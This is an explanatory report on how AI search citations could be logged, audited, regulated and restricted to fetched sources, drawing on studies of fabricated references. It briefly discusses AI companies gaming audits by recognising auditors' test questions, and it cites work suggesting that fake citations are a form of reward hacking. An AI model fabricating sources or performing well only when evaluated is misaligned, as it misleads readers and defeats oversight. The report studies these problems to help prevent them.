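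When an audit checks whether sources support the claims that cite them, the choice of judge can affect the results more than the system under audit. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used three models to check claims that cited YouTube videos. GPT-5.2 flagged 12.2% to 18.7% of the claims as unsupported, depending on the subject, compared with 3.8% to 6.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 3.7% to 6.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.2 mostly flagged claims that overstated what a video said, while the other two mostly flagged details they couldn't trace to the video. A rate of unsupported claims means little unless the auditor names the judge and gives its instructions.

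The auditor should compare the logs in both directions, checking a publisher's logged visits against the company's log and a sample of the company's retrievals against the publisher's log. The second check can expose fetches that the company logged but never made. If an answer relied on a cached copy, the company should identify the earlier fetch that produced it. Customers' invoices sometimes provide another independent count, since Google bills developers by the search query.

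The results should also distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones. In Allaf and Ozcan's study, 13.0% of the responses contained an error that could change a patient's treatment, by the researchers' definition. The rate of hallucinations of any kind ranged from 73% to 100% across models, but the rate of these dangerous errors ranged only from 10% to 16%. Nearly half the questions contained a made-up detail, so the figures don't describe ordinary use. They do show how a single overall rate can exaggerate the differences between products.

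### Who does the audit

| Auditor | Can check without help | Needs from the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| The company itself | Its own records, copies and answers | Nothing, but it needs outside logs to test for missing records |
| A customer | Its own questions, answers and links | Captured copies, the passages in the context, software versions |
| A publisher | Its own articles and server logs | The claims that cite its articles and the passages behind them |
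| An independent body | Answers to its own test questions | A random sample of real records, with copies and software versions |

The company can run an audit every day and fix what it finds, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. If it chooses the population, the judge and what to publish, outsiders have little reason to rely on the figures. A customer such as a hospital has a stronger interest in finding errors and can test the system with questions similar to the ones that matter to it. The customer's contract would need to give it access to the captured copies, because some search tools encrypt the page text they return.

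A publisher is best placed to notice that an answer misrepresents its article. But it sees only its own part of the traffic, and if it is paid per use, it has an interest in finding more uses.

Independent researchers already audit AI search from the outside. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) lists earlier audits that examined whether citations support claims and found that some systems often answer without a live search. But outsiders can't see which passages entered the context or test whether a log is complete. To check these things, an independent body needs access to the company's records and the right to choose the sample and publish the results. It also shouldn't depend on the company for future contracts.

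Such access exposes people's questions about their health or finances. Reviewers could work on the company's premises, with names removed, and take away only labels and hashes. But the company would then control the machines they use, so the auditor should check the hashes on its own equipment.

### Performing well only for the auditor

A company that recognises an auditor's account, or the style of its test questions, could treat those questions differently, for example by running more searches, using a stronger model or checking every citation twice before answering. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, using software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests.

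The best protection is to sample ordinary answers after users have received them. The company first gives outsiders the root of its log. Auditors then select records using a public random number that nobody could have predicted. By that point the company can't improve the chosen answers or swap their records unnoticed.

The auditor can also send questions from ordinary accounts and compare the results with those from its known account. Suppose 12 of 300 citations fail on the ordinary accounts and 3 of 300 on the known one. If the company treated both kinds of account alike and the citations were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 30 audits.

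Auditors should use new test questions each time, because a company that has tuned its system on last year's questions may do well on them without having improved elsewhere. A company could also lower its error rate per citation by adding easy citations for undisputed facts, so auditors should report errors per answer as well as per citation, and count uncited claims.

These measures make cheating harder but don't rule it out. Ansari found no mechanism for governing AI systems in use that would be adequate against a company with the resources of a state.

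### What a stranger should be able to repeat

An audit report should give outsiders enough information to recalculate the error rates and check individual judgements. To recalculate the rates, they need the size of the population and of each group within it, the random seed used to draw the sample, the weights, and the result for every citation, including those that nobody could assess. To check the judgements, they need the claims, passages and identifiers, the instructions reviewers followed, and each reviewer's verdict before discussion. The report should also list the databases searched, the search dates, and the exact version of every model and program used. Where privacy or copyright prevents publication of the text, the auditor can publish hashes of it and let other reviewers read it under supervision.

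Allaf and Ozcan deposited their questions, the raw responses, the coded data and their software, so others can check the coding without querying the models again. Repeating the queries is a weaker test, because the system may retrieve different sources or the company may have changed the model. Allaf and Ozcan also disclose that they posted their protocol a day after sending the first queries, so readers can judge how far they had committed themselves in advance.

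İlter's correction shows why results for each reference matter. The 50 surveys were public, so İlter could reread their bibliographies and overturn the 17.0% figure. But even İlter could not reproduce the first version's statistics for individual papers.

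## Who would keep the records, and what obliges them to

Only the AI company can see the full history of a chatbot's citation, and outsiders can rarely make the company keep it. Two industry groups are now writing standards, mostly because publishers want to know how AI systems use their work.

### Who is doing what in late 2026

In October, NISO (2026) announced a 12-month pilot to develop and test the minimum provenance payload for scholarly content. It has recruited publishers, repositories, AI tool developers and end users to take part. The pilot is funded by participants in TRACE (Trusted Retrieval and Attribution for Content Ecosystems), a collaboration to build infrastructure for AI in research publishing. Also under TRACE, COUNTER is working on ways to track AI usage, and the publishers' association STM and the research organisation Ithaka S+R are studying how AI systems interact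 with scholarly content.

The project is deliberately narrow. Carpenter, Mellins-Cohen and Westin, who describe one of the workshops behind it, concede that the whole scholarly communications industry has very little influence over how companies develop foundation models, so they concentrate on the point where a system retrieves or cites content. If the pilot succeeds, it will produce a tested set of fields, but nobody will be obliged to fill them in.

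SPUR has grown quickly since five British news organisations (the BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Telegraph and Sky News) launched it in February. *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts its membership at over 80, in more than 20 countries, though Sweeting counts 76. One new member is a network of 120 independent and community publishers (Granger, 2026, *AI doesn't adhere to borders*), so the coalition represents many more titles than either count suggests. *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers* (Owen, 2026) reports that the Daily Mail's owner joined the board in November.

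SPUR has had less success with AI companies. Its standard is voluntary, and Abu-Fadel found no sign in October that any AI company had committed to it. SPUR invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft to join an advisory board of about 20 members. None had confirmed by early October, although Google said it "frequently" talks with the coalition. Microsoft sent people to a feedback session, but that does not commit it to the standard. The known plans to adopt the standard come from intermediaries. Digiday's *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* names three startups, TollBit, Redpine and MonetizationOS, that have told SPUR they will build it into their products.

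SPUR scheduled a technical committee meeting for 15 October on "auditing and evidencing", including how publishers could assess the reports they receive from AI companies. Sweeting's account of the coalition, published four days later, does not mention an outcome. Without a way to assess the reports, publishers would have to take them on trust.

### What publishers, readers and AI companies want

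Publishers want usage data for negotiations with AI companies. SPUR co-founder David Buttle, who worked on the Financial Times's deal with OpenAI, told News Machines that early agreements like it were not built around usage data. The AI company knows which articles it fetches and how often, but the publisher sets a price without that information. Publishers also have less advertising income to rely on if fewer people visit their sites. Stanciuc reports that Google sent a third fewer visitors to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier.

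Not every publisher thinks it needs the data. Le Monde has deals with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta that guarantee a minimum payment, and its chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, has asked why it should pay fees to a coalition and let the coalition lead. Buttle replies that OpenAI was paying to avoid a possible lawsuit and will use Le Monde's articles with or without a deal. A guaranteed payment is worth having either way, but when the contract comes up for renewal, it will give Le Monde little evidence of what its articles are worth.

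Academic publishers and librarians use download counts to judge which journals are worth paying for, but a researcher who gets an answer from a chatbot may never open the source article. A journal could lose downloads even as AI systems use it more.

Readers want to know whether a particular sentence is right, but they have little say in most of this work. NISO's group includes end users, but SPUR's advisory board is only for organisations that run the technical infrastructure or license journalism.

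AI companies would benefit from better citations, since customers prefer accurate answers. Jon Slade, the Financial Times's chief executive, told Press Gazette that usage tracking would also make AI output more relevant. In February 2026, Authors Alliance, a US nonprofit that advocates for authors, held a workshop with copyright experts and people who work closely with AI companies. Participants reported no opposition to attribution, but said developers' time was scarce and somebody would have to make a strong business case for it. They also expected that if one company got attribution right and won praise for it, others would copy it.

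Avoiding licensing altogether is currently cheaper. SPUR's technical lead, Alex Springer, says companies can get publishers' content quickly with free credits from scraping and search services such as Exa and Parallel, whereas negotiating permission takes much longer. A full log would also list the articles a company had used without permission, and a publisher suing the company could ask the court for it. Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*, counts about 20 licensing deals between OpenAI and publishers and a similar number of active lawsuits. The threat of liability therefore gives companies a reason to sign licences that require reporting, but also a reason to keep as little evidence as possible until they have signed.

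Sweeting compares SPUR's plan with the DVD. Hollywood studios controlled the encryption on the discs, so manufacturers had to accept the studios' terms to make players that could show Hollywood films. News publishers have no such control over articles that scrapers can already reach. Buttle expects AI companies that refuse to report usage to lose access to the most valuable content, but that will happen only if publishers can keep them out. Some SPUR members are attacking their own sites as a scraper would, to find out which defences work.

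### Records made for billing

Suppose the journal licenses its articles to the AI company and receives reports in SPUR's format. For the drug A answer, the company reports that it retrieved the trial report, put part of it into the context, cited it and showed the user the link. That is enough for an invoice, but the journal can't tell from the reports that the answer gave a figure of 7 mmHg or left out the age limit. The invoice would be the same if the answer had stated the opposite of the trial's result.

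Invented sources are an even bigger gap in payment records. A work that doesn't exist has no publisher to receive a report or send a bill, so the records could be accurate even when an answer is full of invented citations. Billing also gives nobody a reason to track free sources, such as government guidelines.

A licence might not require the company to report its citations. The preview of the SPUR Coalition's profile has a single tier, "Compliant", open to companies at any level of reporting. Its sample licence requires the "grounding" level. In OpenAttribution's glossary, that level covers what a system retrieved and what entered the context, while citations belong to a higher level. These terms date from June, and SPUR may have tightened them since.

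Billing can also tolerate errors that verification can't. If a company leaves out ten uses of an article and reports ten that never happened, the total is correct, but 20 events are wrong or missing. The company also has a financial interest in errors because, as News Machines points out, the party that reports four of the five events would have to pay for them.

Buttle proposes writing audit rights into licences and having intermediaries do the checking. He says this turned rampant fraud in online advertising into a much smaller problem. Audits could produce accurate totals, but publishers would pay for them and would have little reason to pay anyone to compare sentences with passages. Payment could still help readers indirectly, because a company that logs which passages entered the context has done much of the work needed to link them to claims.

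### What the law requires

Existing rules mostly apply to particular uses of AI, or to people who bring its output into court. None requires the company behind a general-purpose chatbot to record how it found the drug A report.

| Rule | Who has to act | Does it reach the drug A answer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Suppliers and professional users of high-risk systems | Not in ordinary use |
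| US Federal Rules of Evidence 902(13) and 902(14) | Someone who wants to use an electronic record in court without a live witness | Only if a dispute over it reaches a US federal court and the record still exists |
| Court rules on filings | The lawyer or litigant who signs the document | Only if someone puts it in a filing |
| A licence that requires reporting | The AI company that signed it | Only if the journal has such a licence |

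The AI Act comes closest to a general duty to keep logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and professional users to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes sorting emergency patients and helping judges research the law, so an AI research assistant that cites case law for a court would normally need logs, but a chatbot answering a relative's question about blood pressure would not.

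An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Even then, the logs may be of limited use for checking citations. Article 12 requires companies to log events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but doesn't mention sources, passages or hashes. It sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must include the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result, which makes them similar to a retrieval record. Regulators can demand a supplier's logs, but Article 12 gives readers no right to see them.

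The US evidence rules make records easier to use but don't require anyone to create them. A party that offers a document in federal court normally has to show that the document is what the party claims, often by calling a witness. Since December 2017, parties have been able to submit a qualified person's written certification instead for two kinds of electronic evidence. Rule 902(13) covers records, such as retrieval logs, generated by an electronic process that produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, such as a captured copy of the trial report. The advisory committee that drafted Rule 902(14) expected people to authenticate such copies mainly by comparing hashes.

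The other side must get notice and a chance to inspect the record, and may still challenge it. In the committee's example, the defendant in a defamation case can argue that someone else put the statement on a web page, even if a certification establishes that the page is authentic. A certified log of the drug A retrieval would also need a qualified person to vouch for the logging system, and that person would probably work for the AI company.

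Courts have been stricter with lawyers than legislators have been with AI companies. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting cases that ChatGPT had invented and then defending them. Some US judges also require lawyers to disclose their use of AI or certify that a person has checked the citations. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a certification rule but rejected it in 2024. In England, the High Court warned in *Ayinde* (2025) that lawyers who cite fake cases risk contempt of court proceedings.

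All of these rules put the duty on the person who signs. A flawless retrieval record wouldn't satisfy the court, because the lawyer still has to find the case in a reliable source and read it. If there is an error, the record might help establish whether the research tool or the lawyer introduced it.

Some plaintiffs have tried to force attribution using Section 1202 of US copyright law, which restricts the removal of copyright information, such as an author's name, from a work. The participants in the Authors Alliance workshop generally thought it unsuitable for this purpose. Congress wrote it in the 1990s with mass piracy of perfect copies in mind, and an AI answer is rarely a perfect copy. Authors Alliance itself filed a brief supporting the defendants in *Doe v. GitHub*, an appeal over how close to identical a copy must be for Section 1202 to apply.

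Publishers are asking governments to require more transparency about AI. *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that British news executives have urged the prime minister to back an AI transparency bill. Seven publisher groups asked the EU and Canada in October for rules that would let publishers see how AI systems use their work, but they proposed no legal text (Rijo, 2026). *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries* also reports that in July, France's competition authority gave Meta 15 days to hand over data on what it owes publishers for their content. Competition law can evidently compel disclosure, but in this case the disclosure went to publishers and concerned payment.

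### Privacy

The most serious objection to keeping records is that they reveal what people ask. Deleting names doesn't fully solve this, because a question about a rare disease in a small town may identify the person who typed it. A court can also order a company to keep records it meant to delete. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times's lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise have erased, and the order lasted for months.

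Records made for payment can also be used to track customers. OpenAttribution's *Service privacy policy* discourages personal information, but the data it covers includes product views, shopping-cart actions and completed purchases. The project's design also lets an AI system add a code to a link that connects a click with the session it came from. The code is valid for 90 days, and a website could use it to look up which other pages the system had retrieved for that visitor. Both organisations have to opt in to the lookup, but the visitor does not.

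Storing the question separately and deleting it early reduces the risk, but doesn't protect users if a court order arrives before the deletion. The company could also give the record to the user. Someone checking an answer about drug A already knows what they asked, so showing them the passage and its hash reveals nothing new about them.

### Copyright in the stored copies

A captured copy reproduces someone else's work, often in full. The closest US precedent favours keeping copies for checking. In 2009, a federal appeals court ruled that the plagiarism checker Turnitin could, without students' consent, archive their essays to compare with later ones. The court considered this fair use, partly because Turnitin used the essays for a new purpose and did not replace them. Private copies that an AI company keeps only to check citations look similar. But the company's answers may compete with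 the articles it copied, and its position would be weaker if it had got around a paywall to obtain them.

European law is stricter. The EU's exception for text and data mining lets companies keep copies only for as long as the mining requires, and a publisher can opt out. It is unclear whether storing a page in case someone later disputes an answer counts as mining. A licence could settle this by permitting a private copy for audits, and publishers have a reason to agree, since they could use the copy to prove that an answer misrepresented them. Without permission, a company could keep the hash, the version and a short passage, but it could not show what the passage left out.

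### Small developers and open models

Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own machines and connect it to a search tool. The model's developer never sees those searches, so a logging duty on model developers would miss them. The duty makes more sense for whoever runs the retrieval software. A search provider could also return a signed record with each set of results, so a two-person company would only have to save the record and add what its own software did next.

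The cost of keeping records depends on the rules. Storing text is cheap at a small scale, but SPUR's preview also requires companies to report each event in real time to a destination the publisher chooses, and they would need engineers to build and maintain that reporting system. Lawsuits could be a heavier burden. Authors Alliance fears that if most section 1202 claims survive the early stages, only large AI companies can afford the risk. A standard could let small operators send reports in batches, or keep records and produce them on request.

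Small publishers could also lose out. If AI systems favor sources with complete metadata, a local newspaper or community archive without DOIs may appear in fewer answers, however good its material is. Systems should therefore not treat missing metadata as evidence against a source.

### Communities that have not agreed

A company may have permission from a publisher or an archive but still lack the consent of the people a record describes. Lo cites the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, under which communities have rights over their records regardless of who owns the documents or the copyright. The University of Virginia protocol that Lo describes allows retrieval systems partly because an archive can remove an item from them if a community withdraws its consent.

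Captured copies undermine an archive's ability to withdraw material. If an archive takes down an oral history at a community's request, the AI company may still have the transcript in its records of every answer that cited it, and rules against tampering with those records would make the transcript harder to remove. Allowing logged deletions would solve that problem, but the company would first have to know about the request. Archives would therefore need a way to send withdrawals to every system that had retrieved the item, just as publishers need a way to send retractions.

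Better attribution does not always help the people it names. Participants in the Authors Alliance workshop described a model trained on Icelandic works with the authors' names left in. It became very good at imitating particular authors, who had not wanted this. The example concerns training, but a retrieval record can cause similar trouble if it names a speaker who agreed to be recorded only on condition of anonymity. Archives could include such conditions in an item's metadata, and AI companies would then have to carry them into the retrieval record and the citation.

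## Whether records reduce invented sources

Retrieval records cost money and create risks for users and communities, so they need to do some good. A record does little by itself to reduce invented sources. If a system makes up a trial of drug A, the log will show no fetch for it, but someone has to compare the answer with the log to notice. By then the reference may already be in a paper, and Zhao and colleagues found that moderators and journals let most invented references through.

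Alternatively, a rule can limit the system to citing works in its log. Software checks every citation before the user sees the answer and removes any to a work the system never fetched.

### Citing only from the log

Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami (2025), in *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval*, describe a rule of this kind for an assistant that answers questions about photonics. Every citation must have an identifier in a table of the evidence from that session. If one doesn't, the software rejects it, and the assistant tries once more or declines to answer. Applied to the drug A answer, a full version of the rule could work like this:

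1. The software fetches the trial report, gives it an internal number, say 7, and saves the title, authors and DOI that came with it.
2. The model writes its sentence and cites "source 7, passage 12". It never writes a title or a DOI.
3. The software checks that source 7 is in the log, that the fetch succeeded and that passage 12 entered the context.
4. If any check fails, the software deletes the citation. The system then searches again or tells the user that it has no source.
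5. If the checks succeed, the software copies the reference details from the record into the answer.

A model can find the right paper and still garble the reference. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, built a tool that keeps the model from writing the reference itself. The tool searches DBLP, a computer science bibliography with over 6 million publications. The model selects papers by their database keys, and the software writes the complete entries to a file. *PaperClaw* (2026) describes a system for writing research papers in which a validator looks up every reference in two indexes and passes only the validated ones to the model that writes the text.

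The software also has to look for references the model writes in its prose, such as "Smith et al. (2024)", because these have no number to check.

Even a well-built rule lets some errors through. The system can fetch the trial report, misread it and cite it for a claim it doesn't support. It can also answer from memory and cite a fetched page that happens to agree. Real pages can also contain invented references. Suppose the system fetches a review article whose reference list includes a made-up trial of drug A. The system writes that "a second trial found the same effect" and cites the review. The citation passes because the review is in the log, and the made-up trial reaches the reader.

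Whether a log reduces invented sources depends a lot on what counts as being in it. If a title in a list of search results is enough, the system could cite one of the Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them. Requiring the text of the work itself would prevent this but would also rule out many paywalled articles. A compromise is to accept a publisher's abstract page and tell the reader that the system saw only the abstract.

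### Trials of similar measures

Apparently, no published trial has tested retrieval records themselves. The closest study, *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026), tested a prompt. It gave two OpenAI models four real papers and asked for a review of earlier research on six subtopics, with at least one citation per subtopic. None of the four papers covered the last two subtopics. In half the runs, the models could cite anything they knew. In the other half, the prompt limited them to the four papers and required a placeholder for any gap.

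Without the rule, GPT-5.2 fabricated 34 of its 135 citations, or 25%. With the rule, it fabricated none of 60. Seven of the 34 had identifiers that don't exist, and the other 27 combined a real identifier with the wrong authors or year, so the test measured both whether sources existed and whether their details were correct. The rule also eliminated citations to real papers outside the supplied set that the model knew from memory, which made up another 41 of the 135. A system with a search tool could get many of these back by fetching the papers first.

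The older GPT-4o mini fabricated no citations in either condition. Without the rule, it wrote confidently about all 60 unsupported subtopics and cited nothing for them. When the prompt required it to flag gaps, it flagged 58 of the 60. A rule about citations alone could lead other models to write confidently without citing anything, so it should come with a requirement to flag gaps.

Jha and colleagues enforced the rule only through the prompt, so users could sometimes override it. When told in a follow-up message that the editor would not accept placeholders, GPT-4o mini broke the rule on 26 of 36 unsupported subtopics and GPT-5.2 on 2 of 24. Most of GPT-4o mini's lapses probably involved real papers outside the set, since it fabricated only four citations. A check in the software would apply regardless of what the user wrote.

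Szeider compared three ways for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete the same 104 vague references, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". The figures are averages over three runs.

| Result | Web search only | Database search, model writes the entry | Database search, software copies the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right paper, all details correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Right paper, details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
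| Right paper, details wrong | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

With web search only, the model sometimes changed unfamiliar names to more common ones, turning "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" into "Manal Abu Hammad". Copying entries from the database prevented this and also stopped the model from leaving out page numbers and DOIs. It didn't help when the model picked a paper the user didn't mean. The study measured whether the model found the right work and gave its details correctly, but not whether the work supported the claim it was cited for. All 104 papers came from the database that the tool searches, which made the test favourable to the tool.

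*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a larger study that used papers that were easier to identify. The researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and lead authors of 931 papers and asked for the full reference details. All three models could search the web and did so for 97.4% of the requests, but 50.9% of the references were completely correct. The share of correct details fell from 92.7% for highly cited papers to 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. The researchers think the models often find the right paper and then write the details from memory, but couldn't observe this directly.

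One fix is to fetch a reference's official record from a service that draws on publishers' data and several databases. This was tested in two ways. In the first, the model looked up the record while it was searching. GPT-5 then got 69.2% of its references completely right, up from 46.1%, and Claude got 70.4%, up from 53.0%. In the second, software fetched the record afterwards and the model used it to revise its draft. Across all three models, the share of completely correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The second method made 0.8% of the correct details wrong, compared with 4.8% for the first.

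The second result is probably too optimistic for ordinary use. According to the published algorithm, the lookup started from the address or DOI in the test set, which a real system would have to find itself. Because all 931 papers exist, the study measured whether details were correct and can't show how often the models invent works. The first version of the fix corrected 49.2% of missing details but only 18.1% of fabricated ones, often because the model had looked up the wrong paper.

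Rao and colleagues tested a similar measure for web addresses. They gave three models 435 questions and a tool that reports whether a link works. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a separate tally of the final answers, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links were classed as probably invented. The tool checks only whether an address exists, and between 10% and 20% of the links gave no clear result, mostly because sites blocked the check. In an earlier trial, the much smaller GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing links that had already been flagged, in some cases for 14 rounds, which is another reason to let software make the final decision.

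Checking whether a source supports a statement requires a different method. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) starts with five retrieved passages and produces an answer in three stages. The model first drafts an answer with citations, and an entailment checker discards every statement that the cited passages don't support. The model then extracts useful evidence from each passage separately, and the same checker filters that evidence. Finally, the model combines the remaining statements into one answer and keeps their citations.

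The tests covered five open-weight models and four sets of questions. The main measure, scored from 0 to 100, combines the share of statements that the citations support with the share of citations that are relevant. The average score was 6 to 12 points higher than with ordinary prompting, depending on the model. Llama 3 8B rose from 44 to 56. In a separate test on one set of questions, removing the entailment checker lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 78 to 69 but hardly changed how often its answers were correct.

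These results don measure how often models invent sources, because every citation pointed to a supplied passage. The scores also appear to come from an entailment model, so some of the gain may only reflect agreement between that model and the method's own, similar checker. On questions that call for long explanations, the method gave less complete answers than ordinary prompting for all five models, presumably because the checker threw out some useful statements.

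### A rough estimate

None of these studies followed references into finished papers or reports, so the effect of the rule outside the laboratory has to be estimated. A simple model multiplies three shares:

reduction = share of invented sources that come from systems with the rule × share of those that the rule catches × share of cases where nobody bypasses it.

Bypassing the rule includes persuading the system to drop it and getting the same kind of reference from another chatbot. With the assumed values, the reduction is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.4275, or about 43%. A reduction of that size would remove about 63,000 of the 146,932 invented references that Zhao and colleagues estimate for 2025.

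The next table changes one value at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Value | Low case | Reduction | High case | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From systems with the rule (0.5) | 0.2 | 17% | 0.8 | 68% |
| Caught by the rule (0.95) | 0.8 | 36% | 1.0 | 45% |
| Not bypassed (0.9) | 0.7 | 33% | 1.0 | 48% |

The first value matters most because it is the least certain and has the most room to improve. A perfect rule that nobody bypassed would reduce invented sources by only 50% if half of them came from systems the rule didn't cover.

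That first value is also easy to overestimate. Suppose people take 800 references from systems that search and follow the rule, and 200 from systems that write references from memory. If 1% of the first group would have been invented without the rule, and 10% of the second group are invented, that makes 8 and 20 invented references. The rule covers 80% of all the references but only 8 of the 28 invented ones, or 29%, and the estimated reduction falls to 24%.

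A company can raise the share by applying the rule to every answer, including those the model writes without searching. The model would then have to fetch a work before citing it, or give no reference. Since Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT searched in only about 6% of its replies, this choice could matter more than any improvement to the checks.

Bypassing matters if the rule exists only in a prompt. When the user insisted, GPT-4o mini kept to the rule on 10 of the 36 unsupported subtopics. If it did no better in ordinary use, the estimated reduction would be 13%. Most users wouldn't insist like that, so this is close to a worst case.

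### Do readers check citations?

Sceptics have good reasons to expect less than 43%. People can still copy references from systems without retrieval, and the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested without web search fabricated between 10.2% and 98.4% of their responses. Many researchers also don't check what they copy. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a survey in which 39 of 94 authors said they paste reference entries without checking them, and 13 of 75 said they cite papers suggested by AI without reading them. Of 30 reviewers, 77% said they don't check references thoroughly. The samples are small, but people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

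Ordinary readers seldom open citations. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, and some participants got random citations taken from other people's questions. Participants inspected citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and just hovering over a citation number to see the address counted as inspecting.

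In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students used nine chatbots and judged the accuracy of the answers. Students hovered over and clicked references at the highest rates with ChatGPT, about 22% and 12% respectively. They still mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. A retrieval record is harder to read than a web page, so even fewer people would probably open one.

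*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly. Of these, 94.7% said they verify answers some of the time but not always, and only 14 people said they always check. This seems to differ from the earlier finding, but the two are compatible, since someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say "sometimes".

People may not catch bad citations just by looking at them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reported that people spent longer on a task when the answer came with references, but found no evidence that they noticed when the references were invalid.

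A badge saying that an answer has a retrieval record could even make things worse. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people trusted answers with citations more than answers without, even when the citations were random, though random citations earned less trust than relevant ones. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues took a high-confidence label to mean that the system had already verified the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Their experiment with 5,151 people is somewhat reassuring, because source and confidence labels only slightly affected how people judged an answer. The effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right, though outside an experiment they often never find out.

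### Why the rule could still work

The rule doesn't depend on readers, because the software removes an invented source whether or not anyone would have clicked on it. The evidence on reader behaviour is therefore a strong argument against relying on logs alone, but a weak one against enforcement. It is also a reason not to display a badge for merely keeping a log.

Records could also help during training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) hypothesises that training itself encourages fabrication. An invented citation looks as well supported as a real one to an evaluator who doesn't check, and checking takes enough effort that most training and evaluation skips it. If that is right, making models bigger won't solve the problem. A log would make one part of checking very easy, because a program could compare each citation with the list of fetched works and penalise any that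 aren't on it.

It is harder for supporters of records to show that the log is necessary, since a company could instead block every reference that an existence checker fails to find in public databases. But that filter would also block many real reports, books and articles in languages that the databases cover poorly. A rule based on the log would allow any of these that the system had fetched. However, a database lookup can sometimes distinguish a real journal article from a convincing fake on a website, which the log can't do. It makes sense for a company to use both, with the log to determine what the system may cite and the lookup to flag fetched works for further checking.

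None of this resolves the objection about references from systems without the rule. Only wider adoption of the rule, or checks by the journals and courts that receive the documents, would address those references.

### A trial that would settle it

A randomised trial could measure the effect directly. Researchers would recruit people about to write something with references, such as a literature review, and randomly assign each person to one of four versions of the same AI system.

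| Version | Keeps a record | Cites only from the record | Shows the record to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four versions would use the same model and search engine. Comparing B with A would test the effect of recording, comparing C with B would test the effect of enforcement, and comparing D with C would test the effect of showing the record. The trial should assign each person to one version, because someone who saw several might carry habits from one to another.

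The main outcome should be the share of invented references in the finished documents, not in the chatbot's answers. Participants could still use other tools, so the result would include references they got elsewhere. Two people who didn't know which version a participant had used would check every reference that software couldn't find. They would also check a sample of references to see whether the details are correct and the sources support the claims. The researchers should count uncited claims and useful references too, since a system could avoid inventing sources by citing almost nothing. To test the worry about badges, they could ask participants how much they trust a few answers, some of which are wrong.

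The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose 2% of the references in group B are invented and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 43% reduction, at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 3,300 references per group if the references were independent. But a document with one invented reference is more likely to contain others. With 20 references per document and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the researchers would need 2.9 times as many references, or about 9,500 per group. That is about 475 writers per group with one document each. If only 0.39% of references were invented, as on arXiv, they would need about 2,500 writers per group. The trial could be smaller if it started where invented references are more common, for example among students or new authors.

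A university could run the trial with an open-weight model and its own search software. An AI company could run a much larger one by assigning accounts at random, but outsiders should choose which outcomes to measure in advance and do the checking. In either case, before participants submit their work, the researchers should tell them about any invented references.

A trial lasting a few weeks would probably find little difference between A and B, because a log that nobody reads can't change an answer. Logs could still help if developers used them over several months to find and fix faults. The trial would detect this benefit only if it continued through a few updates, with one team improving version A without the logs and another improving version B with them.
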